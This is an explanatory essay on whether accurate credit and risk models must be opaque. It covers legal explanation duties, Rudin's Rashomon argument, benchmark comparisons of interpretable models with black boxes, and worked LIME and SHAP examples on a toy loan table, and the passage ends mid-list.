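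None of these laws requires proof that an explanation is faithful to the model, though the GDPR and Regulation B do require the explanation to be true. The CJEU refers to principles "actually applied", and the commentary on Regulation B refers to factors actually considered. The Vienna court had asked directly whether CK must receive enough information to check that the decision rested on what the company told her. The CJEU did not grant her that. It described the explanation she was owed and noted her separate right to check whether her personal data are correct. It is mostly up to data protection authorities and courts to check the explanation itself, and they can demand to see more than she can. The Bureau's footnote about validating approximations comes closest to requiring proof of faithfulness, but a lender could presumably meet it with tests on a sample of cases.

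An authority with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual, however complex the model is, by changing the entries, running the model once and seeing whether the decision changes. The claim that something was a "principal reason" is harder to check, because the commentary accepts two ways of ranking reasons that can give different results for the same refusal. Anyone trying to prove such a claim would first have to decide what "principal" means.

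## Why might an accurate model have to be opaque, or not?

A lender with a readable model can meet most of these legal duties by stating its rule. The usual argument for using a black box anyway is that it predicts better. Researchers disagree about whether there is any theoretical reason to expect that.

Part of the case for a trade-off is simple mathematics. If a lender considers only interpretable models, it chooses from a subset of the models it would otherwise consider. The restriction therefore either leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged or raises it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, point out that this holds whatever "interpretable" means.

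Suppose the loan rule describes exactly who repays, and applicants are spread evenly over the eight rows of the table. If the lender allows only one-question models, its best choice is to approve everyone with a stable income. That model gets one row wrong, (1,0,0), and so misjudges 12.5% of applicants. Allowing a second question doesn't help, because the best two-question tree still gets one row wrong. A third question removes the error. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) calls this lost accuracy the "price" of interpretability, and notes that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Here the loss is 12.5 percentage points if the lender allows at most two questions, and zero if it allows three.

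The statistician Leo Breiman thought that making a model interpretable usually made it considerably less accurate. He had helped to create CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and later invented random forests. In a 2001 essay he urged statisticians to use whatever algorithm predicts best, but he saw a drawback that he called the Occam dilemma: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes this line and Breiman's grades for decision trees, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

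DARPA's much-copied chart expresses the same idea. It plots performance against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but less accurate end. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, complained that the chart was based on no data. The axes have no units, and it isn't clear which algorithms anyone would run to reproduce it. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a neural network from 2018 would not be a fair test of readable models. Since DARPA's managers called the chart "notional", the complaint applies mostly to people who cite it as evidence.

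### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin mainly objects to using a black box for high-stakes decisions and adding a post hoc explanation. She begins with accuracy, finding that complex classifiers often do no better than simple ones when the features are meaningful, as income and credit history are, and analysts prepare the data well.

She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, from records that included typed trouble tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Her team made larger gains by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions, and refitting the models. This is compatible with the inequality between H and H′, which compares models on the same data, because her team kept improving the data.

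She then claims that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be a readable model that made the same predictions, and nobody would need the black box. So an explanation of a real black box must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell that theirs is wrong.

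An explanation may predict a model's outputs well but still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she studied, so an explanation based only on race could match most of the predictions, even though the model never uses race.

Black boxes also cause practical trouble. A loan officer who knows about an applicant's signed job contract can't tell how much it should change an opaque score. Typing errors like those that affect COMPAS also add up: with 130 entries and a 1% chance of error in each, about 73% of forms contain at least one. Adding an explanation to a faulty black box leaves the staff with two models to check. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models, which supply their own faithful explanations. (Some researchers who work on logical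 explanations dispute that readable models explain themselves.)

The claim that explanations must be wrong is convincing for an explanation that stands in for the whole model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines an explanation this way, as a simpler function that approximates the model, and notes that the number of functions simple enough to read grows exponentially with the complexity a reader will tolerate. There are still far too few of these functions to match every possible model. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ functions have a description of at most 1,000 bits, while 30 yes/no features allow more than 2 to the power of a billion different classifiers. Almost all of those classifiers have no short exact description, although the models that lenders train are not a random selection of them.

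The claim is much weaker for partial explanations. "You would have got the loan with a stable income and collateral" can be exactly true of a network with a million weights, even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. Rudin also objects to such statements because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, and the data may not show which change is easiest for this applicant.

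### Many good models

Her explanation of why accurate, readable models should exist comes from another idea in Breiman's essay. He noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) turned this observation into a theory in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*.

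Let F be a class of models, L(f) the expected error of a model f on new cases, and f* the model in F with the lowest expected error. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that are nearly as good as the best, calculated as the size of this set divided by the size of F. Researchers can't compute L exactly because it depends on cases that haven't happened yet, so they use the error on the training data instead.

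Three yes/no features allow 2⁸ = 256 different classifiers. If the loan rule is exactly right about who repays, any other classifier gets at least one of the eight rows wrong, which lowers its accuracy by at least 12.5 percentage points. With a margin of 7 points (θ = 0.07), the Rashomon set therefore contains only the loan rule, and the ratio is 1/256, or about 0.4%.

Semenova and colleagues compare a complex class with a simpler class inside it. If at least one simple model belongs to the complex class's Rashomon set, the lender can search the simple class alone, even if nobody knows which model it is. With probability at least 1 − ε, the lowest training error in the simple class will be no more than L(f*) + θ + √(ln(1/ε)/2n), where n is the number of training records. The last term allows for an unlucky sample, and is about 1.5 percentage points with 10,000 records and 99% confidence.

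One argument for why the Rashomon set should contain a simple model treats the simple class as a random draw from the complex one. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the Rashomon set, a draw of 526 models is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are in the set, the draw has to be 5,156. Semenova and colleagues admit that this is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random.

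Their more realistic answer assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. If both assumptions hold, a Rashomon set large enough to hold several well-separated balls of models contains at least one simple model for each ball. A practitioner can look for signs of a large set by running several standard algorithms. If they all perform about equally well, it may be worth searching for a readable model that matches them.

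### How noise enlarges the set

This would explain why simple models do well when the Rashomon set is large, but not why the set would be large. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) point to randomness in the outcomes. Two loan applicants with identical files may differ in whether they repay, perhaps because one later loses her job.

Suppose each applicant in the loan table has a one-in-four chance of doing the opposite of what the rule predicts. The exact rule is now wrong 25% of the time. A model with one wrong row errs on 75% of the applicants in that row instead of 25%, so the mistake adds 50% of one eighth, or 6.25 points, to its overall error rate. Without noise it added 12.5 points. All eight models with a single wrong row, including the one that uses only income, now fall within the 7-point margin, so the Rashomon set grows from one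 model to nine.

The 2023 paper traces how noise affects both the models and the analyst's choices. Noise makes a model's errors more variable, which widens the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. The analyst sees this gap in validation tests and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. With a larger share of good models to choose from, the analyst may be able to find one that is simpler still.

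Semenova and colleagues found that the ratio fell as models became more complex in 19 datasets, as predicted. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and kept the class of trees the same, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these, not on tight theoretical bounds.

A high ratio is not much evidence by itself. A model belongs to the Rashomon set if it performs nearly as well as the best model in its own class, so a class of uniformly mediocre models has a very high ratio. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the third step, in which the analyst sees the simpler class do at least as well on new data.

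Dziugaite and colleagues explain how a simpler class of models can produce a more accurate trained model even though the best model in the class is no better. They split a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error, which is the extra error from ending up with a different model because the data are limited. Suppose the best model in a flexible class has 10% error, but the lender's data lead it to one with 15%. If the best model in a readable class has 12% error and the same data lead the lender to one with 13%, the lender does better with the readable class.

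With many more records, the lender would get closer to the flexible class's 10%, and the advantage would shift to the flexible class. Noise shrinks the differences between models even with unlimited data, as the loan table shows, but it doesn't make the one-question model more accurate than the exact rule. So the argument for readable models is strongest when data are both noisy and fairly scarce.

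### Noisy and noiseless problems

Rudin's 2025 paper uses the theory to answer Breiman. In a noisy problem, such as predicting repayment, rearrest or many medical outcomes, the outcome is partly random even when the features are known. In a noiseless problem, such as detecting a chair in a photograph, the input determines the answer. Rudin argues that the Occam dilemma generally disappears in noisy problems, provided simple models can approximate complex ones well. In noiseless problems, the Rashomon effect may be much weaker, and neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing.

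Breiman's examples, such as predicting ozone levels, were noisy, so Rudin has to explain why Breiman saw a dilemma there. She argues that he compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. A linear model must raise or lower the predicted risk by the same amount for each year of age, while an additive model, with a separate curve for each feature, can let the risk fall and then level off. CART builds a decision tree by using rules of thumb to choose its questions, so it may miss a much better tree of the same size. Rudin thinks Breiman mistook CART's performance for that of decision trees in general.

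Bruce Hoadley, a contemporary of Breiman's who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told him much the same. Hoadley reported that all his models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

Some of this dispute is about what counts as simple. Rudin and colleagues concede in their 2021 survey that making a model very small almost always reduces its accuracy. They deny that making it interpretable generally does so, since they let the meaning of "interpretable" vary with the subject. Breiman's claim seems right if an interpretable model has to be a three-line rule, but doubtful if it can be a page of curves. But a flexible definition also makes Rudin's claim harder to refute, because when a critic finds that one constraint reduces accuracy,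 a defender can always suggest another.

How noisy a problem is can also depend on which data are collected. Loan repayment looks random to a lender who records three features, but part of that randomness may come from missing information, such as the applicant's daily bank transactions. If so, adding those records makes the problem less noisy and weakens the case for expecting a simple model.

### Does a simple model exist, and can anyone find it?

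The theory depends on simple models approximating complex ones, which becomes difficult with many features. Semenova and colleagues list known results from approximation theory, including one for models that divide the feature space into N fixed boxes and predict a constant in each. For a broad class of smooth functions with d features, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving that error takes twice as many boxes with one feature and 1,024 times as many with ten. Real models may depend on only a few features, but proving that an approximation exists does not show that a person could read it.

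Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied how deep a decision tree has to be to imitate a given classifier. They fix the kind of question the tree may ask and prove that, if those questions are simple enough in a technical sense, exactly one of three things is true:

- No tree of this kind can get arbitrarily close to the classifier for every distribution of data.
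- Trees can get arbitrarily close, but the accuracy required sets no general limit on the depth they need.
- One fixed depth is enough, whatever the accuracy required and however the data are distributed.

Whether a decision tree can reproduce a classifier that accepts every point inside a circle depends on which tests the tree can use. If it can test only a point's horizontal position, it fails. If it can test which side of any straight line the point lies on, it succeeds, but it is expected to need more tests as the data get closer to the circle's edge. If no data fall in a narrow band around the edge, a fixed number of these straight-line tests is enough, because a polygon drawn within the band separates the points perfectly.

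So any general guarantee in which depth rises with accuracy can be replaced by one in which it doesn't. A smooth slope like the one on DARPA's chart therefore seems unlikely to be a general law. But a fixed depth can still be large. Every classifier with 30 yes/no features has an exact tree of depth 30, and such a tree can have more than a billion endings. Bressan and colleagues also don't consider how hard it is to find the tree.

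Finding a readable model can take a lot of computation. Rudin describes the search as minimizing the share of training cases misclassified plus λ times the model's size. If λ is 0.01, another condition is added only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are computationally hard in general. Dziugaite and colleagues note that learning a short logical formula can be intractable even when learning a longer, less readable one is not.

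An exact search for the best model doesn't always take as long as the worst case. Checking every possible list of if-then rules might take a laptop until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. But CORELS, a program that uses theorems to skip most of the candidates, found the best list for a set of Florida criminal records in under a minute. An exact search, unlike a failed search by rules of thumb, also shows that no better model exists in the class, at least on the training data, so it can measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model.

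Rudin suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A lender might break such a rule without knowing it if nobody had yet found that model. Her weaker proposal would require companies selling black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would be easier to enforce and would make the companies look for interpretable models.

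### Which of the good models should decide?

Models that are nearly equally good may give the same applicant different decisions and different reasons, as the nine loan models in the noisy example show. Under the one-question model, a stable income would be enough for the applicant with no income, credit history or collateral. Another of the nine requires both an income and a good credit history. A third approves anyone with at least two of the three features, so she could qualify without an income. A fourth, which is wrong only about the top row, would give her the loan as she is.

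Each of these explanations can be perfectly faithful to its model, so what the applicant hears depends partly on which model the lender happened to choose. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, and they would presumably reject the one that lends to people with nothing. This is a good reason to prefer readable models, because a lender who picks a black box from the same set may never notice how odd it is. But the applicant still doesn't know why the lender should use one sensible model instead of another that would treat her better.

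Breiman had used the Rashomon effect to warn against a related mistake, assuming that a model that fits the data also describes how the world works. Two statisticians may fit different models to the same data, find that both pass the usual tests, and draw different conclusions. The warning applies to readable models too. An applicant can learn from a lender's accurate rule how the lender decides, but the rule may be a poor guide to what makes people repay.

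### Images and language

The Rashomon argument offers little support for readable models of images or text. These problems are mostly noiseless in Rudin's sense, and their raw features mean almost nothing individually. A classifier that used only five pixels would therefore be no easier to understand, whereas a short list of influential features can explain a loan decision.

Rudin proposes changing the design of the network. In one bird classifier, a special final layer compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat. It then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than a post hoc account of it. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from.

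A person can follow the bird classifier's final sum, but not how its earlier layers computed that two heads were alike. Rudin and colleagues distinguish such partially interpretable models from fully interpretable ones, whose whole calculation a person can understand. The bird classifier suggests that partial interpretability need not reduce accuracy much on images, a weaker claim than Rudin's claim about tables of meaningful features.

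A noiseless problem can still have a simple solution. For example, a tree with three questions exactly reproduces the original loan table, which has no noise. But without noise, the theory gives a developer less reason to expect a simple model before looking for one.

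## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up in practice?

The Rashomon argument gives a lender some reason to expect that a good readable model exists when outcomes are noisy. To measure how much accuracy a readable model gives up, the lender has to build both kinds of model and test them on the same new cases. Researchers have made this comparison many times, mostly on tabular data with meaningful features, and the readable model is often a generalized additive model (GAM).

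A GAM gives each feature its own curve. To score an applicant, it reads the height of each curve at her value and adds the heights to a constant:

g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

E[y | x] is the expected outcome for someone with features x. The function g is fixed. For yes/no outcomes, it usually converts a probability into log-odds, so that the sum can take any value. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

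In a GAM, the curve for one feature cannot depend on another feature. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals, which peak at the morning and evening commute on working days but around midday on days off. A GAM has only one curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns. The usual fix is to add terms for selected pairs of features, such as hour and working day, and draw each one as a heatmap. The readable pneumonia model had terms like these.

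An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves out of small decision trees. It starts with flat curves and fits a tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the feature's curve, then does the same for each of the other features, and repeats the whole cycle many times. Each tree at this stage uses only one feature, so all the trees for a feature such as income add up to one step-shaped curve. The EBM adds terms for pairs of features afterwards. XGBoost, a popular black box, also adds up small trees fitted to errors, but each tree can use several features, so the result doesn't separate into one curve per feature.

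An optimal sparse decision tree minimizes Rudin's sum of training error and model size, where each ending adds λ to the sum. On the loan table, the exact tree has four endings and no errors, while the tree that uses only income has two endings and 12.5% error. The exact tree has the lower sum when λ = 0.01 (0.04 against 0.145), but the income tree does when λ = 0.1 (0.325 against 0.4).

### A short rule list against COMPAS

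The best-known measurement in this debate uses a rule list, a series of if-then rules applied in order. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used CORELS to predict whether people in the Florida records would reoffend within two years. Rudin prints one of the resulting lists, which predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no rearrest for everyone else.

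Angelino and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and tested each list on the part that CORELS had not used to build it. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests, so the two methods were about equally accurate. Both had much higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white ones, although anyone can read the list and see that it doesn't use race.

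The tie is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS to make this yes/no prediction. It is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS may not be a very good one. CORELS may also have had an advantage over a ready-made product, because its training data came from the same dataset as the test cases.

### How large is a gap of 0.017?

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets, tuning every model. They found no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability. Interpretable models could still do slightly worse on average, since a strict trade-off would require them to do worse every time.

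Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, report the average loss on eight classification datasets. Four tuned black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM with smooth curves and 0.883 for a linear model.

AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a lender paired 1,000 future defaulters with 1,000 people who will repay, a model with an AUC of 0.917 would rank about 917 pairs correctly, and the GAM would rank about 900 correctly. The pneumonia models' scores were also AUCs.

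But a lender makes decisions at a cut-off, and AUC doesn't measure how many of them would change. Suppose the scores of people who would repay and people who would default follow bell curves of equal width, and the lender sets the cut-off so that it turns away 10% of those who would have repaid. The black box then catches about 75% of future defaulters and the GAM about 70%. A lender using the GAM would therefore approve about 50 more of every 1,000 future defaulters who apply, which could be expensive for a large lender. If the scores were distributed differently, the same gap in AUC might change almost no decisions, because the models might differ only in how they rank people safely above the cut-off.

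The 0.917 is an average over four black boxes, so a lender who picked the best one for each dataset would probably see a larger gap. But the GAM had no pair terms, and adding them might have recovered some of the loss.

Selbæk and Hammer mainly wanted to test post hoc explanations. They added up the feature effects given in an explanation of a black box and used the total as a prediction. These predictions reached an AUC of 0.895 with SHAP, 0.845 with LIME, and 0.890 with partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output as one feature varies.

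If a lender keeps the black box and explains it with one effect per feature, the explanation shows roughly what a GAM would have shown. It leaves out the interactions between features that the black box can use to predict, and those interactions are probably why the black box is more accurate.

The test can also measure how well an explanation reproduces the black box's outputs. Across the study's thirteen real datasets, SHAP accounted for about 80% of the variation in those outputs, partial dependence for 70% and LIME for 54%. SHAP's lead depended on the features being related to each other. When Selbæk and Hammer generated artificial data with independent features, partial dependence did slightly better, as their theory predicts.

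### Foundation models for tables

Black boxes have improved since these comparisons began. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. A lender, for example, gives it past applications with their outcomes, and it predicts new cases without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested one such model, TabICLv2, on four collections of classification datasets. They compared it with CatBoost, a boosted-tree black box, and with several readable models, including their own, TICL³.

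| Mean accuracy (%) | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM is within a point of CatBoost on three of the collections and two points behind on TALENT. It trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression does far worse than the EBM on every collection, which supports Rudin's complaint that people judge interpretable models by the weakest ones. The study used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so the results may not hold for a bank with millions of past loans.

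TICL³ comes closest to the foundation model's accuracy because it is built using that model. It first fits one linear model, shared by all cases, to the foundation model's predictions. For each new applicant, it then uses the foundation model's internal representation to find up to 400 similar past applicants, and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. It makes the prediction with the sum of the two models, which is a linear rule for that applicant alone.

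The applicant can check that the weights add up to her score, but the weights don't show how her features determined which past applicants the system compared her with. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with zero weight may still have affected the result this way. Collateral, for example, might have no weight in her rule but still be why the system grouped her with people who defaulted. By itself, the shared linear model was right 76% of the time on ten datasets. With the local correction, it was right 90% of the time, so most of the improvement came from a step in which an opaque network chose the examples.

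Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tried to make a neural network's internal workings readable. Their method splits the network's last hidden layer into many separate signals, attaches a short rule to each, such as "unmarried, under 38 and with fewer than 12 years of education", and predicts from a weighted sum of the signals. They measured macro F1, the average across classes of a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. XNNTab scored 0.700 against XGBoost's 0.716 on a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, and 0.878 against 0.942 on a much larger dataset about forest cover.

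Plain logistic regression scored 0.701 on the credit data, so XNNTab gained nothing there. Explaining one credit decision with XNNTab takes about 19 rules, while explaining one from a forest takes about 115. XNNTab's rules describe its signals after the fact, and Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that some signals have no rule. A person probably could not follow such a model the way she can follow a tree.

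### Predicting amounts instead of categories

Readable models seem to lose more accuracy when they predict a number, such as how much a borrower will repay. Eisenberg and colleagues measured the typical error on 119 such datasets as a fraction of the spread in the outcomes. It was 0.48 for TabICLv2, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.60 for the EBM.

The paper with the bicycle example found a similar pattern. XGBoost beat a plain GAM on twelve of fourteen datasets with numerical outcomes, but on only five of ten classification datasets. The paper's model, CALM, lets a feature have several curves and uses simple conditions to choose between them, such as one curve for working days and another for days off. Where XGBoost was ahead, CALM closed about a third of the gap while adding about eight curves to the GAM.

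One possible reason is that a classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of a cut-off. The features in the loan table interact, because collateral matters only for applicants with an income and no credit history. Yet the additive score 2·x1 + x2 + x3, with a cut-off of 3, gets every decision right. An additive model could not be exact if it had to predict an amount that followed the same pattern.

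The best choice of readable model also depends on the type of prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were consistently the best on the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes. There was no stable ranking on the 79 classification datasets, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. The study compared readable models only with one another, so its results don't measure how much accuracy they lose relative to a black box. The results do suggest that a lender should try several readable classifiers before concluding that readability requires a large loss of accuracy.

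### Images and language

No model that a person can read from start to finish competes with large networks on photographs or text. The best attempts make only the last steps readable. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a prototype network, the kind of bird classifier that Rudin describes. On a standard collection of 200 bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network it was built on. However, its comparisons with prototypes can mislead people about what the network detects.

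A concept bottleneck network first predicts features that people have named, such as the colour of a wing, and then chooses the species from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reported an error rate of 19.9% for this kind of network on the same birds, against 17.5% for a standard network. The bottleneck version was slightly more accurate than the standard one at grading arthritis in knee X-rays. It also requires somebody to label the concepts in the training images.

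*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that gives each word several components researchers can inspect, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. An ordinary opaque network still computes the weights in that sum. The model needed 170 million parameters to match an ordinary one with 124 million, and both are tiny by current standards.

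### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from tuning. Nori and colleagues (2019) introduced a widely used EBM program in *InterpretML*. They compared it with other models using each model's default settings, although they recommend much heavier settings for the most accurate EBM. Such a comparison partly measures how well programmers chose the defaults. Kruschel and colleagues searched for good settings for every model, which makes their result more convincing.

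Billa and colleagues point out that researchers often publish comparisons to introduce a new model, and that these comparisons can unintentionally favour it. This concern applies to the comparisons for TICL³, XNNTab and CALM.

The choice of datasets matters too. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns were yes/no, and their test can't distinguish between explanations on such columns. That was reasonable for their purpose, but yes/no features are common in lending, and flexible curves help a GAM less when a feature has only two values. Billa and colleagues removed rows with missing entries and dropped datasets that had too many of them, but a lender can't discard applicants so easily.

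The studies also measure interpretability loosely, if at all. Billa and colleagues use stand-ins such as the size of a tree, because they have no objective way to compare the readability of a tree with that of a set of curves. Such stand-ins can be badly misleading. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, two common scores that reward simplicity rated the damaged versions higher than the originals. Size also doesn't show whether readers know what the features mean. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, then built models that favoured the features with good ratings. The models remained accurate, but nobody has yet tested whether people understand them better.

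### Can people read the readable models?

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings. They asked participants to predict a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they thought they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also didn't find that interpretable models were easier to understand than black boxes, and they suggest that extra information about a model may confuse people.

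This result undermines both sides of the argument. If people understand a shallow tree no better than a black box, choosing the tree may reduce accuracy without helping them. The result does less to weaken the case for auditing, because an auditor can spend days checking every branch of a tree, which she can't do with a large network however long she has.

Pair terms make a GAM more accurate, but people may have particular trouble reading the heatmaps that show them. The CALM paper reports a study in which 25 people were asked how a bicycle-rental prediction would change with the hour. They answered 34% of the questions correctly from a GAM with pair terms, and 54% from CALM's curves. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning did no better than the others with the heatmaps. The study was small and did not vary the order in which people saw the two models,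 so practice may explain part of the difference.

Single curves can mislead as well. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that different sets of curves can give almost the same predictions. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves the predictions unchanged, but centring each curve on zero easily fixes this. Related features cause more trouble, as they do for the weights of a linear model, because part of one feature's effect can be moved into the other's curve without making the predictions worse.

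Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in which three known features directly affected the outcome. A model using those three had a typical error of 0.528, and replacing one of them with a related feature that had no direct effect raised the error to 0.539. Both sets of curves are faithful to their models, but someone who saw only the second might easily make the mistake Breiman warned about and conclude that the substitute affected the outcome and the real cause didn't.

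## How do statistical methods explain a black box, and where do they fail?

A lender that keeps a black box needs a separate method to explain its decisions. Most of the common methods change the model's input and record how the output changes. The loan model is small enough that we can apply each method by hand to the refusal of the applicant with no income, credit history or collateral, (0,0,0), and compare the results with the table.

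### LIME

LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a message or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs the black box on every copy, then fits a linear model with only a few features to the outputs, giving less weight to copies further from the original. The coefficients of that model are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

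where f is the black box, G is a class of simple models and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ records which parts of the original it keeps, D is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues fix the maximum number of features, select the features with a standard statistical method and then fit the coefficients. Using 5,000 altered copies, a laptop took less than three seconds to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

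The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so sampling is unnecessary. If all eight rows have equal weight, the best linear fit gives income a coefficient of 0.75, and credit history and collateral 0.25 each. If instead each changed feature divides a row's weight by four, so that LIME concentrates on people similar to this applicant, the coefficients fall to 0.36 for income and 0.16 for each of the others. They approach zero as the neighbourhood shrinks further, because no single change would get her the loan.

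LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model is simpler near the instance being explained. Here, though, the linear model fits worse when nearby points count for more. It accounts for 73% of the variation in the decisions with equal weights, but only 43% with the steeper ones. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model can be too non-linear for any faithful linear explanation, even near the instance, and suggest showing users an estimate of the fit. That would be useful here, but it wouldn't help them choose σ.

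### SHAP

SHAP starts from the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction, and divides it among the features. To do this it needs a value for every coalition, meaning every subset S of the features. The usual value is the model's expected output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary:

v(S) = E[ f(x) | the features in S have the applicant's values ]

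If N is the set of all features, the SHAP score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering. The score is therefore the change in expected output when feature i is added to the features already fixed, averaged over all orderings.

For the refusal, let approval count as 1 and refusal as 0, with all eight inputs equally likely.

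| Features fixed at 0 | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Income, with or without others | 0 |
| Credit history only | 1/4 |
| Collateral only | 1/4 |
| Credit history and collateral | 0 |

Three features can come in six orders. In two of them, income comes first and lowers the expected output from 3/8 to 0. In another two, income comes second, after credit history or collateral, and lowers the expected output from 1/4 to 0. In the last two, income comes third and changes nothing, because the expected output is already 0. The average of the six changes is −5/24. The same calculation gives −1/12 each for credit history and collateral, and the three scores add up to −3/8.

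A randomly chosen applicant has a 37.5% chance of approval, and this applicant has none. SHAP attributes about 21 points of the difference to her lack of a stable income and about 8 to each of the other two factors. The 21 points don't measure how much a stable income would raise her chance. If she gained one and changed nothing else, her chance would still be zero.

An applicant who lacks only an income, (0,1,1), could get the loan by finding one. Her scores are −11/24 for income and +1/24 for each of the other features. Income has the most negative score for both applicants, but its sign and rank don't show that gaining an income would be enough to get this applicant the loan and would not, on its own, help the other.

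The scores also depend on the people in the comparison. Suppose half of all applicants have an income, half have a good credit history, the two are unrelated, and nobody has collateral. Income and credit history now score −1/8 each. Collateral scores 0, although the model hasn't changed and collateral would still get this applicant the loan once she had an income.

The case for SHAP rests on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions that meet three conditions:

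- The numbers add up exactly to the model's output for this input.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets zero.
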